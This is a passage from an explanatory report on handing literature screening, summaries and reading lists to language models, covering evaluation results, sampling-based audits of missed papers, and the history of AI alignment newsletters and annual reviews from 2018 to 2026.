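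The workload would be manageable for conference papers. Suppose staff spent half an hour, six times McMaster's allowance, on each of the 999 safety papers that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026. That comes to 500 hours, or about a third of one person's working year. If a fifth of the papers passed and four people spent 15 minutes rating each, the ratings would take another 200 hours, which fifty volunteers could share at four hours a year each. Covering the roughly 72,000 papers a year in arXiv's artificial intelligence category would take 6,000 hours even at five minutes each, so software would have to screen them first. McMaster could train its model on almost 100,000 human judgments, and nobody in AI safety has a similar collection. A language model can screen papers without such a collection, but somebody would still have to measure its mistakes.

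McMaster's check on rejected articles would be the easiest part to copy. The editor of a one-person newsletter could reread ten randomly chosen rejects each month and publish a list of every paper they considered. Readers could then tell whether the editor had missed a paper or rejected it, which users of most medical textbooks still can't do.

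## Handing screening, summaries and reading lists to AI

McMaster's filter learned from almost 100,000 human judgments. A researcher can now set up a rough equivalent for a single question in an afternoon, using either a program that learns from a few dozen decisions or a language model that follows written instructions. Many researchers also ask language models to summarise papers or recommend which ones to read. A model that screens papers can drop a relevant one without anyone noticing, and an inaccurate summary can leave the reader with a false belief. If many people let the same model pick their reading, they may all read the same few papers.

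### Two ways to screen abstracts

The older method is active learning, in which a program chooses what a person should label next and learns from each answer. ASReview, a free tool developed at Utrecht University, applies it to abstracts in these steps:

1. The reader loads the search results, perhaps 5,000 titles and abstracts, and marks at least one relevant paper and one irrelevant paper.
2. The program turns each abstract into numbers, for instance by counting its words and giving more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the pile.
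3. A simple statistical model uses the marked papers to estimate how likely each unread paper is to be relevant.
4. The reader sees the unread paper with the highest estimate and marks it relevant or irrelevant.
5. The program updates all its estimates and shows the next paper.

ASReview sorts papers by likely relevance without rejecting any, so the reader sees most of the relevant ones early and decides when to stop. The order depends on the examples the reader gives it. If the first examples all use the term "deceptive alignment" (an AI system behaving well in training to hide other goals), ASReview will give a lower rank to a paper that studies the same thing under another name. The program mostly shows the reader papers near the top of the ranking, so the mistake may go uncorrected for a long time.

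A language model can screen papers without examples. In *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) give the model a research topic, criteria for including and excluding papers, and the title and abstract of one paper. The model labels the paper "relevant" or "irrelevant" and adds a short explanation. A paper passes only if it meets every criterion for inclusion and none for exclusion. The researcher then reads a sample of the explanations to find unclear criteria, rewrites those criteria and runs the screen again.

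Li and colleagues tested how well 11 models screened papers on three topics in materials science, using 200 to 440 expert-labelled papers per topic. They scored each model by averaging the share of relevant papers it found and the share of irrelevant papers it rejected. Seven models scored above 90% on every topic. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best, could screen 10,000 abstracts in about three and a half minutes for $41, while a person judging two abstracts a minute would need 83 hours. But on the narrowest topic, GPT-5.6 Sol missed about one relevant paper in eight, judging from the published scores.

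Researchers who screen results with a language model can also search more broadly. The Ariane analysts could not read hundreds of results, so they kept adding search words, and on some searches they lost most of the best documents. Li and colleagues tested a broad search for papers that report the density of certain glasses, which are hard to find because the figure is usually in a table, not in the title. They retrieved 14,997 records, had the model screen the abstracts and then the full texts, and ended up with 205 papers. An earlier team that searched by hand had found 48 from the same publisher. The model's output also included the location of the data in each paper, so that a person could check. A safety researcher could use the same method to look for every paper that reports how often a monitor caught a particular kind of attack.

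The wording of the criteria makes a large difference. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models on papers about automating literature reviews. Compared with a general question about relevance, asking whether an abstract met the inclusion criteria raised the average score by 17%, and asking about the exclusion criteria too raised it by 29%. The score combines recall and precision but gives recall more weight. But more detail can also make a model stricter. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) ran 515 prompts on three older open models. Prompts that included the selection criteria gave a better balance of recall and precision, while shorter prompts with less information gave higher recall.

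Some screening errors come from ambiguous terms. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) found that models and human experts disagreed because of key terms with fuzzy boundaries, too much weight on keywords, and wrong guesses about a paper's topic. AI safety has many such terms. "Alignment" can refer to matching images with captions, "control" is a branch of engineering, and "safety" appears in thousands of papers on self-driving cars. A reader should define these words in the screening criteria and list their other meanings as reasons to exclude a paper.

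### How many relevant papers they find

The strongest result so far comes from otto-SR, a 2025 system that uses language models to produce systematic reviews. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that it found 96.7% of the relevant papers among 32,357 records from five medical reviews, while graduate-level researchers screening for comparison found 81.7%. The system correctly rejected 97.9% of the irrelevant papers, and the researchers rejected 98.1%. If 2% of papers are relevant, just under half of the papers selected by either would be relevant, so the system's advantage is almost entirely that it misses fewer relevant papers.

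The researchers' recall is similar to what other studies have found for trained people, though it seems low. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025), three researchers screened 800 abstracts and found between 72% and 78% of the relevant ones. An earlier study cited in that paper put recall at 87% for one trained screener and 97% for two working separately. A model could therefore miss some relevant papers and still match one person working alone.

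The otto-SR team also had the system redo and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, the network whose reviews McMaster's service covers. In the typical review, it wrongly excluded no studies. Across all 12, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the additional studies were presumably published later. Two people checked the discrepancies. The added studies made the result statistically significant in two reviews and removed its significance in one. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants an agent to watch a topic every week, although the test covered a single update rather than months of unattended monitoring.

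arXiv received 6,008 papers in its artificial intelligence category in September 2026, and screening them all with AI would cost about $25 at the price Li and colleagues paid. If 30 of them were relevant to a safety researcher, a tool with otto-SR's error rates would find 29 of those and wrongly flag about 126 others. A single human screener with the error rates in the otto-SR study would find 24 or 25 and take 50 hours.

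A test with many relevant papers is a poor guide to how many false alarms a model will produce in ordinary use. Sanghera and colleagues built a set of 800 abstracts, about a third of them relevant, and 93% of the papers that Claude Sonnet 3.5 passed were relevant. They then ran the model on all 119,695 records from the same 23 reviews, of which about 0.2% were relevant. Its recall stayed at 82%, but its precision fell to under 10% because relevant papers were so much rarer. A reader would have had to go through about 10 papers to find each relevant one, up from about 1.1. GPT-3.5, with a prompt that strongly favoured inclusion, missed no relevant papers in either test, but it also passed more than half of the irrelevant ones. On the full set, a reader would have had to go through about 250 papers to find each relevant one.

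All of these were medical reviews, where the criteria are fairly concrete. Much of AI safety is closer to the research screened in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026). That research was about how people interpret other people's gaze. A paper could track eye movements without being relevant, or be relevant without describing itself in those terms. The review leader first removed 4,160 papers with clearly irrelevant titles. The leader, a team of four student assistants and several language models then separately screened the remaining 1,131 harder cases.

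The leader found 82.9% of the eligible papers, the students 82.3% and GPT-5.4 82.6%. GPT-5.4 got this result with about 100 papers at a time, but its recall fell to 66.8% when it received all 1,131 in one file. Gemini 3 also did worse with the single file. The study did not vary batch size on its own, so something else about the long conversations may have caused the drop, but splitting the papers into batches takes almost no effort.

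Figalová and colleagues also reran the model on the same batches with the same instructions. Overall recall hardly changed, but the two runs disagreed on 94 papers, including 29 eligible papers that only one run kept. Someone who checked only the overall figures would have missed this inconsistency.

Running a model twice and keeping every paper that either run passes helps much less than pairing the model with a person. Two runs of GPT-5.4 together found 87% of the 316 eligible papers. Each run missed about 17%, so if their errors had been unrelated, they would have missed only 9 of the same papers. They missed 40 of the same papers. GPT-5.4 and the review leader missed only 9 of the same papers, so together they found 97%. Two human screenings did slightly better, at 98%. These percentages are somewhat too high, because the study could count an eligible paper only if at least one of four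 screeners (two human, two AI) had passed it, but the gap between 40 and 9 shared misses is still large.

| Evaluation | Records | AI recall | AI precision | Human recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 32,357 from five medical reviews | 96.7% | about 48% at a 2% base rate | 81.7% |
| Sanghera and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 800, a third of them relevant | 81.9% | 92.5% | 72.0% to 77.5% |
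| The same model | 119,695, about 0.2% relevant | 82.3% | 9.6% | not tested |
| Figalová and colleagues, GPT-5.4 in batches | 1,131 on the meaning of gaze | 82.6% | at least 53% | 82.3% and 82.9% |
| The same model, all papers at once | the same 1,131 | 66.8% | at least 54% | 82.3% and 82.9% |

Older and smaller models vary more. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies in each of five reviews, while Qwen 2.5 found as few as 77%. Qwen 2.5 also saved the most work, so it would have looked best to anyone who measured only time. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a review, measured a recall of 68% for one Llama model and 80% for a newer one, and let neither reject papers alone.

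### When to stop looking

A reader who uses active learning has to decide when to stop screening, and one who uses a language model has to decide whether to trust its rejections. Most people judge by whether the results look good. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, by David Blair and M. E. Maron (1985), showed how misleading this can be. They studied lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit, who had about 40,000 documents to search by keyword. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on each question, and they had the searches revised until they were satisfied.

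Blair and Maron then sampled documents that the searches had not retrieved and mixed them into the ones being judged, without telling the lawyers. On average, the searches had found about 20% of the relevant documents (their recall). The lawyers were satisfied because they could see only that about 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant (their precision). Many of the missing documents used words that the lawyers hadn't searched for. The lawyers searched for "accident", for example, but people who wrote about the accident at the centre of the case at the time had often called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty".

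An active-learning tool can also give the false impression that no relevant papers are left. It puts papers with familiar wording first, so a run of irrelevant ones after a few hundred papers may only mean that the relevant papers with familiar wording have run out. Any that remain would be the ones that describe the subject differently.

A random sample of the unread papers gives a better answer, but it rules out less than most people expect. Suppose 5,000 papers are left, and the reader checks 150 of them at random and finds none relevant. If 2% of the pile were relevant, the chance of drawing 150 irrelevant papers in a row would be about 0.98¹⁵⁰, or just under 5%. So the reader can be 95% confident that no more than about 2% of the pile is relevant, but that could still be 100 papers.

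Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick version of this calculation. Whether the result is good enough depends on how many relevant papers the reader has already found. The last column of the table assumes 100.

| Unread papers checked, none relevant | Relevant papers that could remain among the 5,000 | Lowest recall consistent with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 290 | 26% |
| 150 | about 100 | 50% |
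| 500 | about 28 | 78% |
| 1,300 | about 10 | 91% |

These are upper limits at 95% confidence, and the true number of missed papers may well be zero. But a reader who has found 100 relevant papers and wants to be sure that they make up at least nine-tenths of the total would have to check about a quarter of the pile. For most purposes it makes more sense to check 150, accept the limit and report it. An author who plans to claim that no study has tested an idea should check more.

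Zabaleta and Lin used such a sample to audit a screening system that combined the votes of several models. They had chosen a combination that missed none of the relevant papers in their test set. They then ran it on 40,981 new records. It passed 4,165, of which people judged 1,767 relevant, and rejected 36,816. Zabaleta and Lin read a random 500 of the rejects and found two that should have passed. That rate, 0.4%, is low, as they say, but across all the rejects it comes to about 147 missed papers, which puts recall at about 92%. Because this estimate rests on only two papers, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 530, which would put recall between 77% and 99%.

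The test set had suggested a recall of 100%, but it was drawn from 2,000 records, only 52 of which were relevant. Even if the combination had been tested on all 52 and missed none, its true miss rate could have been as high as 6%. Anyone who reads that a screening tool has perfect recall should ask how many relevant papers it was tested on.

The same caution applies to a more recent model. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of how language models help to test software, used Claude Opus 4.8 to screen 2,245 records. Two people then checked every paper the model had kept and a sample of those it had rejected, 385 in all, without seeing its decisions. The model had kept all but one of the papers that both people wanted, for a reported recall of 99.1%. That figure has the same flaw as McMaster's first headline figure, because it counts the one miss found in the sample but makes no allowance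 for misses among the 1,860 rejects that nobody checked. If the sampled rejects were typical of the rest, true recall was 93% at most.

### Summaries that claim too much or leave things out

A screening error can make the reader miss a paper, but an error in a summary can be worse because the reader may repeat it. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for conclusions that the summaries had made broader. For example, a paper may report that a drug improved the health of patients in one trial. A summary that switches to the present tense and says the drug improves patients' health makes a claim about patients in general, and a summary that recommends the drug goes even further beyond the finding.

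Most of the models made the claims broader. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with expert-written summaries of the same medical articles, and the models' summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. Asking the models for accuracy did not help and seems to have made the problem worse. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, which is unusual in tests of language models.

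Broad claims can be true. Researchers routinely generalise from samples, and a doctor who reads that a drug "reduces" blood pressure knows that someone tested it on particular people. In AI safety, the limits of a study usually matter more. Suppose that in an experiment, a monitor caught 80% of sabotage attempts by one model on one set of coding tasks. If a summary says that monitors catch 80% of sabotage attempts, a policy adviser might apply that figure to models and tasks that nobody has tested.

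The models in this study date from early 2025 or before and are far behind the current ones. Later evaluations have mostly looked at omissions instead. Zabaleta and Lin asked 22 open-weight models to extract information from the full texts of 888 papers, and compared their answers with those of human readers. Accuracy was 97% for the year of publication, but for the type of method a paper used, the models' answers overlapped with the human ones by only 37%. The best models recovered just 30% of the results the human readers had listed and 25% of the limitations.

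Part of that gap may come from the scoring. Another language model judged the matches, though the researchers had calibrated it against human judgments, and two careful people would also list somewhat different limitations for the same paper. Stronger commercial models may well do better. Even so, the finding matters for anyone who reads a summary instead of the paper. Authors use the limitations section to say how far their result extends, and if the summary leaves this out, the reader can't tell whether it overstates the main claim.

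Models can be more reliable than people when the question has a definite answer. The otto-SR system extracted 4,495 data points from 495 medical studies with 93.1% accuracy, while human researchers were 79.7% accurate. Asking for the number of participants or the exact model version is therefore much safer than asking for an open-ended list of results or limitations.

A summary of many papers also depends on which papers went into it. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, started with 280 papers on how food systems change. They had a language model select the best ones and write a review, then had it write another from papers they had selected themselves. The two selections overlapped by only 20%. Nobody asked the model for a particular slant, but the review based on its own selection was mainstream and technocratic, while the one based on the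 researchers' selection was critical and paid attention to power. The researchers had included more work from outside the dominant Western research community.

The comparison covered only one topic, and the researchers were judging their own selection against the model's, so it doesn't show that theirs was better. But someone who read only one of the reviews would have had no reason to suspect that the other was possible. Lahlou and colleagues also found that they could correct most of the problems with further instructions, but only because they already knew the field. AI reviews are therefore less useful to people who are new to a subject, who are probably the most likely to want them.

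### A thousand AI agents choose their reading

Screening tools apply a reader's criteria, but a researcher can also ask an agent what is worth reading without giving it any. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) studies what happens when many agents choose this way and can see one another's choices.

Chupilkin gave 1,000 agents the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Each agent was a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol with no memory and no assigned interests. It saw the papers in a random order and listed any number that it would read in full. The agents were split into ten groups of 100. In five groups, agents chose without information about the others. In the other five, they chose one after another, and each saw how many earlier agents in its group had selected each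 paper.

| | Chose alone | Saw earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| Papers selected per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers that at least one of the 500 agents selected | 90 | 73 |
| The same within an average group of 100 | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Papers that received 80% of a group's selections | 22.6 | 13.2 |

Agents that saw earlier choices each picked fewer papers, and their choices were concentrated on a smaller set. The shorter lists don't explain the concentration, since it stayed the same when Chupilkin randomly trimmed every group to an equal number of selections. The favourites were nearly identical whether or not agents saw earlier choices, so popularity mostly strengthened preferences that the agents already shared. But chance also played a part. When agents saw earlier choices, a paper that was 10 percentage points ahead after the first ten agents was still about 3 points ahead among the remaining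 90, whereas almost none of an early lead remained when agents chose alone.

A second experiment tested the effect of chance directly, with 200 more agents in 20 groups of ten. Chupilkin took 20 papers of middling popularity and gave a random half of them a head start of five made-up selections. In a paired group, the other half got the head start, so every paper could be compared with itself. Agents selected papers with a head start 60% of the time and the same papers without one 14% of the time. The gap of about 46 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, and it was no smaller for the last five agents than for the first five.

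That is a much stronger effect than a place at the top of the NBER's email had on human readers, but the two experiments are hard to compare. In Chupilkin's experiment, the first agent in each group saw ten papers with five selections and 104 with none, a far starker signal than most readers get. The head start also drew attention away from the other papers, so part of the gap may come from those papers doing worse than usual.

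The experiment has other limits. It used one model at a low reasoning setting, one journal in one year, and one set of instructions. The agents had no information about who would read the papers or why. They never had to open one, so a long list added no work for them, whereas a person who selects 17 papers has filled most of a month's reading time. The agents that saw earlier choices also received an explanation of the counts, and that explanation alone may have affected their choices. The study does not show that the papers the agents neglected were good. The agents' choices correlated weakly with citations and hardly at all with downloads, but neither measures quality.

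Even when the 500 agents chose alone, without the influence of popularity, they left 24 of the 114 papers unread, and one paper was on every agent's list. The agents were copies of one model and brought the same interests to the task, whereas 500 economists would have brought different ones. If everyone in a field asked that model what to read, they would share its blind spots. This matters especially when a language model builds a list of safety papers that many people then use.

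A researcher can avoid some of this by giving the agent a specific question and leaving out citation counts, likes and other people's picks. In Chupilkin's experiment, the agents without this information covered more of the journal. The researcher can look at popularity after the agent has chosen.

### What to hand over, and how to check it

Screening against written criteria is the safest of these jobs to delegate, because people have tested it most and a reader can audit it. Researchers should ideally do this audit before relying on the tool, by mixing 20 papers they know are relevant into the pile. These should preferably come from colleagues or reference lists, so that they don't all use the same vocabulary. If the tool drops three or four of them, the criteria need revising. If it keeps all 20, it could still be missing up to 14% of relevant papers.

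Sampling the AI's rejects every month gives a steadily better estimate of how many are relevant. Checking 50 abstracts takes less than half an hour at the usual rate of two a minute. If a year's sample of 600 contains no relevant papers, no more than about 0.5% of the rejects are likely to be relevant. The monthly samples can be combined only if the model and the criteria stay the same, so the reader should record both and restart the count when either changes. When missing a paper would be serious, a person should also screen the pile, because the human and AI errors in the gaze study overlapped so little.

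Summaries work well for deciding whether to read a paper, but much less well as a substitute for reading it, at least when the reader plans to cite the result or act on it. It helps to ask the AI for specific facts, such as which models the researchers tested, on how many tasks and compared with what, and for the exact sentence that supports each answer. The reader can check those sentences in a minute or two. The limitations are better read in the original, because the models in Zabaleta and Lin's test left them out more often than anything else.

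Choosing papers without set criteria is the hardest job to audit, because there is no agreed list of what the agent should have picked. The reader can at least check how narrow the choices are by giving the same pile to a different model or a colleague and comparing the lists. It also helps to read one randomly chosen reject in full every week or two, because this brings in papers that neither the agent nor the reader would have picked. If the reader keeps finding good papers this way, the agent is a poor guide.

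## Newsletters and annual reviews in AI alignment, 2018 to 2026

Researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, delegated their choice of papers to curators years before language models could do the job. Curators select and often summarise work for others. Few follow strict written criteria, so readers depend on one person's taste, knowledge and willingness to continue. Several of the best-known curators have published accounts of how they worked, how long it took and what they thought they were missing.

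### Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter

In early 2018 someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested that its members take turns collecting new papers for one another. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student there, was already doing this for himself and offered to do it for everyone. After a trial of almost two months within CHAI, the Alignment Newsletter's first public issue came out on 9 April 2018, and new issues followed most weeks. Shah (2019) explains the method in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*.

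A typical entry had a summary, which described the work in terms its authors would accept, and an opinion, which gave Shah's own view. Shah thought the opinions were probably the key feature. Authors tend to be too positive about the ideas they chose to work on, so a researcher who wasn't involved can help readers judge how much a result matters. At first the summaries only helped readers decide whether to open a paper, but they grew longer, and Shah began to write some so that most readers could skip the original.

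Every entry also went into a public spreadsheet, and Shah described the newsletter as a weekly list of changes to it. A researcher who came across an interesting paper could search the spreadsheet for the title, read the summary and opinion, and decide whether to read the paper. Researchers who use a curator's work this way spend no time reading it in weeks when nothing relevant appears.

Shah left strong criticism out of the public version and put it in a private version for CHAI. Shah expected that talking to the authors would improve a bad first impression of their work about nine times in ten, and didn't want to alienate people or spread a mistaken objection through the field. This policy is easy to defend, but it gives readers less reason to rely on the opinions. If authors are too positive about their work and Shah holds back criticism, readers still get a somewhat too favourable picture,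 and they can't tell whether a lukewarm comment reflects a serious doubt.

### What it cost and who read it

By April 2019 each issue took 15 to 20 hours, including 2 to 5 from Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, two researchers who had joined as writers. Shah had spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter in its first year, about half of it on reading and note-taking that Shah would have done anyway. The other 300 to 400 hours were roughly as much time as Shah had spent on two research projects combined.

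The extra work grew over the year from 4 or 5 hours a week to between 8 and 10, because Shah no longer wanted to read so many papers for personal benefit. New curators can share notes they are already making. Once they know the field, they have to read for other people, so more of their hours become extra work even if the total stays the same.

The readership grew quickly without advertising. The numbers of people in this table are calculated from the percentages.

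| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share who opened an issue | just over 50% | about 39% |
| People who opened an issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Share who clicked a link | 10% to 15% | about 4% |
| People who clicked a link | about 90 to 130 | about 100 |

The number of people who opened the email doubled, but the number who went on to an original paper or post hardly changed. Shah attributed this to fuller summaries and fewer items per issue. If so, many of the additional readers were delegating the reading as well as the choice of what to read.

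Each issue of the newsletter took 17.5 hours, so in 2019 it would have saved as much time as it took if each person who opened it saved a little over two minutes. But Shah was writing mainly for technical safety researchers, and estimated that only 100 to 200 subscribers would be working in safety research, strategy or policy, even if most people in those fields had subscribed. If 75 of them opened an issue, it had to save each of them 14 minutes. Skipping one paper they would otherwise have read would save that much, but reading the newsletter also took time, and it was so long that Shah doubted most people finished it.

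Shah could not tell whether the newsletter saved anyone time. Readers commented on its content only once every three or four weeks. Of 25 randomly chosen subscribers Shah looked up, six were researchers with no obvious interest in severe risks from AI and five were hard to identify. Shah's best guess was that the newsletter was worthwhile because it led researchers to follow work outside their own specialties. But Shah also thought it entirely possible that the newsletter only improved the reputation of CHAI and the field.

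A 2021 reader survey drew 66 responses, including at least one duplicate. Respondents rated the newsletter and its parts on a scale from 1 ("useless") to 5 ("this is amazing").

| Part of the newsletter | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Newsletter overall | 4.47 |
| Regular summaries | 4.27 |
| Highlights | 4.02 |
| Opinions | 3.95 |
| Source of interesting things to read | 3.91 |
| Issues devoted to a single topic | 3.88 |

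Readers rated the newsletter's summaries higher than its opinions, which Shah had considered the key feature. In written comments, they most often said that the newsletter helped them keep up, especially with work not on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. The survey mainly reflects the views of enthusiastic readers, because fewer than 3% of subscribers responded and those who had lost interest had probably stopped opening the emails.

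The ratings, like the usage figures for McMaster's medical alerts, don't measure whether readers knew more as a result. A curator could test this fairly easily by choosing 40 borderline papers, covering a random half of them, and asking readers a few months later which of the 40 they had heard of and what each paper found.

### One person's view of the field

In 2019 Shah worried that he had too much to cover. That September, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced a larger team with eight active summarisers, who could choose to be paid, as well as a formal application process and a separate publisher. The new writers helped the newsletter return to a weekly schedule after it had slipped to every two weeks. But by 2021 more than half of the contributors had stopped writing, and Shah again wrote most of the content.

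The literature had kept growing, but the newsletter now covered fewer items in more depth. Shah had developed a settled view of which problems mattered and was choosing articles partly because they fitted it. Shah acknowledged this, adding that other researchers would make quite different choices and that the newsletter had become a worse overview of the field. A larger share of its items was probably relevant to readers who shared Shah's view, but readers who wanted to follow the whole field missed more of it.

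Shah also usually required an article to contain something conceptually new, and so normally left out replications unless the original result had seemed doubtful. Shah often skipped good work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, because it was hard to understand. A reader who relied on the newsletter might have concluded that this work had stopped.

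The harm Shah worried about most was an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it and then take the agreement as further evidence. If nearly everyone in a small field reads the same newsletter, 30 researchers may hold a belief that they all got from one paragraph. If one of them asks the others for a second opinion, it won't be independent. The Ariane analysts faced the same problem with news reports that shared a source.

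In 2019 Shah thought the risk was low because the newsletter contained so many ideas that readers would forget most of them. Only a big idea repeated in many issues could spread this way. The obvious candidate was Shah's disagreement with the approach to AI safety associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the subject, but that approach was still common among researchers. A commenter added that the format clearly separated the authors' claims from Shah's opinion, which would discourage uncritical agreement. Shah replied that what mattered was what happened when the opinion was wrong.

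The argument from volume weakened over the next two years, as the newsletter shrank to fewer items chosen to fit one view. There is still no good evidence that it spread a false belief. It probably had a larger effect on what readers paid attention to, and that effect is harder to correct because readers had no chance to disagree with the decision to leave a paper out, as they could with an opinion Shah printed.

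The same commenter suggested printing two people's opinions on one paper. This would have taken an hour or two per issue and immediately shown readers where informed people disagreed.

### How the newsletter ended

Shah's policy, described in the 2019 retrospective, was to continue the newsletter for three months after any decision to stop, so that readers weren't suddenly left without it. Instead there was a long gap after issue 171. The Alignment Newsletter Podcast's audio version of the next issue, *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022), is dated 5 July 2022. In that issue, Shah apologised for the gap, explaining that Shah had been busy and "a bit tired of writing it". Shah intended to resume but could not promise a weekly schedule.

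One more issue followed, about new language models from DeepMind, the AI company where Shah was working by then. The Alignment Newsletter Podcast released the audio version on 21 July 2022 and still listed it as the latest episode in April 2026. Shah's own index of issues, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), also ends with that issue, number 173.

The *Alignment Newsletter* had more than 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, during the long gap, so lack of readers was not the reason. The figure comes from the newsletter's encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In a later online discussion, one person proposed that a forum hire part-time staff to produce a replacement, arguing that the job didn't need someone of Shah's ability. Another disagreed, saying that summarising papers well is hard and having useful opinions on them is harder.

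The newsletter had a publisher, written standards and people Shah had trained, so someone else could in principle have taken it over. But as contributors gradually left, Shah chose not to recruit more, because the newsletter was becoming a record of Shah's own views. This made each issue easier to produce, but it also made the newsletter almost impossible to hand over.

### Larks's reviews for donors

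A writer using the name Larks reviewed the field once a year from 2016 to 2021, mainly to help people decide where to donate. Larks compared each AI safety organisation's budget with its output, and with its cash reserves to show how urgently it needed money. Larks likened the work to a stock analyst's, and in 2018 knew of nobody else attempting it.

The reviews were also a reading guide. The 2021 edition gave many papers a paragraph of description and frank opinion, plus a topic tag that readers could search for. Larks advised against reading it from start to finish. Some entries contained information that a search of the papers would have missed. In 2021, for example, Larks praised a paper on machines that learn by imitating a teacher. A forum post about the paper explained that it dealt with "mesa-optimisers", trained models that pursue goals of their own, but the paper never uses that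 term, so a keyword alert for it would not have found the paper.

Comparing organisations was harder than describing papers. In 2021 Oxford University had temporarily banned its Future of Humanity Institute from fundraising, so the institute could not share its finances and Larks had to guess its budget. Larks also pointed out that the reviews understated the output of large academic groups, because they covered everything from an organisation that published one report but only a sample of CHAI's much larger output. After the 2020 review, someone pointed readers to a page where the research group AI Impacts described its year more fully than the review had.

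*Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, a reader's response, called summarising a whole year's research "a heroic undertaking" and drawing conclusions for donors much harder still. The response was written with support from a monastic community, which suggests how few people were paid to do this kind of work.

Larks's 2021 review was the last in the series. In it, Larks apologised for cutting corners because of a day job, family life and computer games. Larks had also acquired many conflicts of interest, some confidential, and told readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation reviewed. Limited time and these conflicts probably explain why the series ended. Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field, because anyone who knows the organisations well enough to compare them is likely to work with, fund or advise some of them eventually.

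Nobody fully took over the comparison for donors. In 2023 a new annual survey, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, referred to "the late Larks reviews" but said that directing donations was not its main aim. It included estimates of funding and staff, but by 2025 the survey had stopped compiling public funding figures.

### The Shallow Review of 2025

The Shallow Review, a project of the consultancy Arb Research, sorts a year's technical safety work into about 70 research agendas, such as detecting lies by AI models. Its authors call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry. The third edition covers December 2024 to November 2025. Shallow Review's *Methodology* describes how the team put it together:

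1. The team gathered arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, everything by about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, and posts about AI on the related site LessWrong. They added conference pages, a year of Twitter, and links collected by four other curators.
2. A language model removed links that looked irrelevant and assigned the rest to agendas.
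3. The team found that this automated work had systematic omissions, so they went through all the links that a cautious version of the filter had kept, and reclassified them by hand.
4. Team members divided the agendas among themselves and wrote the entries. For most agendas with no public output that year, they asked the people involved whether they had missed anything.
5. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed the draft of about 80 pages, and the team then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

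The team also tried having AI reorganise the list of agendas to fit the papers, but the results weren't very good. They ended up giving models one simple task at a time and watching the results closely.

The manual pass could correct links the model had put under the wrong agenda, but it could not recover links the cautious filter had already removed. The team does not mention randomly checking the rejected links in its published method, so the number of relevant links it missed is unknown. Anyone could estimate that number by checking a random sample, because the team released its code and the candidate links.

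The review's published totals don't agree. The figures in one passage are about 700 links included from more than 2,000 collected, while those in other passages are about 800 included from 3,300 candidates. The lists under the agendas add up to just over 800 items, but the same work can appear under more than one agenda, so 700 may be the number of different items and 800 the number of listings. The team also added many links by hand, which could explain part of the difference in both totals. With either pair of figures, the team kept roughly a quarter to a third of what it collected.

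The 2023 edition had about 200 links, the 2024 edition about 300 and the 2025 edition 800. The 2025 edition attributes the increase to a more thorough search as well as growth in the field, which it estimates at around 20% a year. Growth of 20% would have produced only 360 links, and even a doubling, as happened with safety papers at the large conferences that year, would have produced 600. The earlier editions therefore probably left out a lot of work that the 2025 search would have found.

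The dozens of invited reviewers did not catch every error. After publication, a reader from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, reported that the entry on its work listed three outputs with correct links but invented titles. The entry also cited a nonexistent critique at an obvious placeholder web address. When another reader asked how much AI assistance had gone into the review, the team answered that they had written it entirely themselves, and pointed to their account of how they used language models, which included the final formatting. A few bad titles among 800 do little harm, but only someone who knew the work noticed these. Before citing an item from such a list, a researcher should at least open the link.

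The review also excludes policy, strategy and misuse, so it offers little to a policy researcher who wants an overview. According to the review, the omission of a paper or person is not strong evidence against their relevance.

There was no sign of a 2026 edition by early December 2026, but one on the same schedule would cover work up to the end of November and could hardly have appeared yet. The authors have considered replacing the annual edition with a continuously updated one, and they expect the field to outgrow a list compiled by hand, even with help from language models.

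### A database that Claude read

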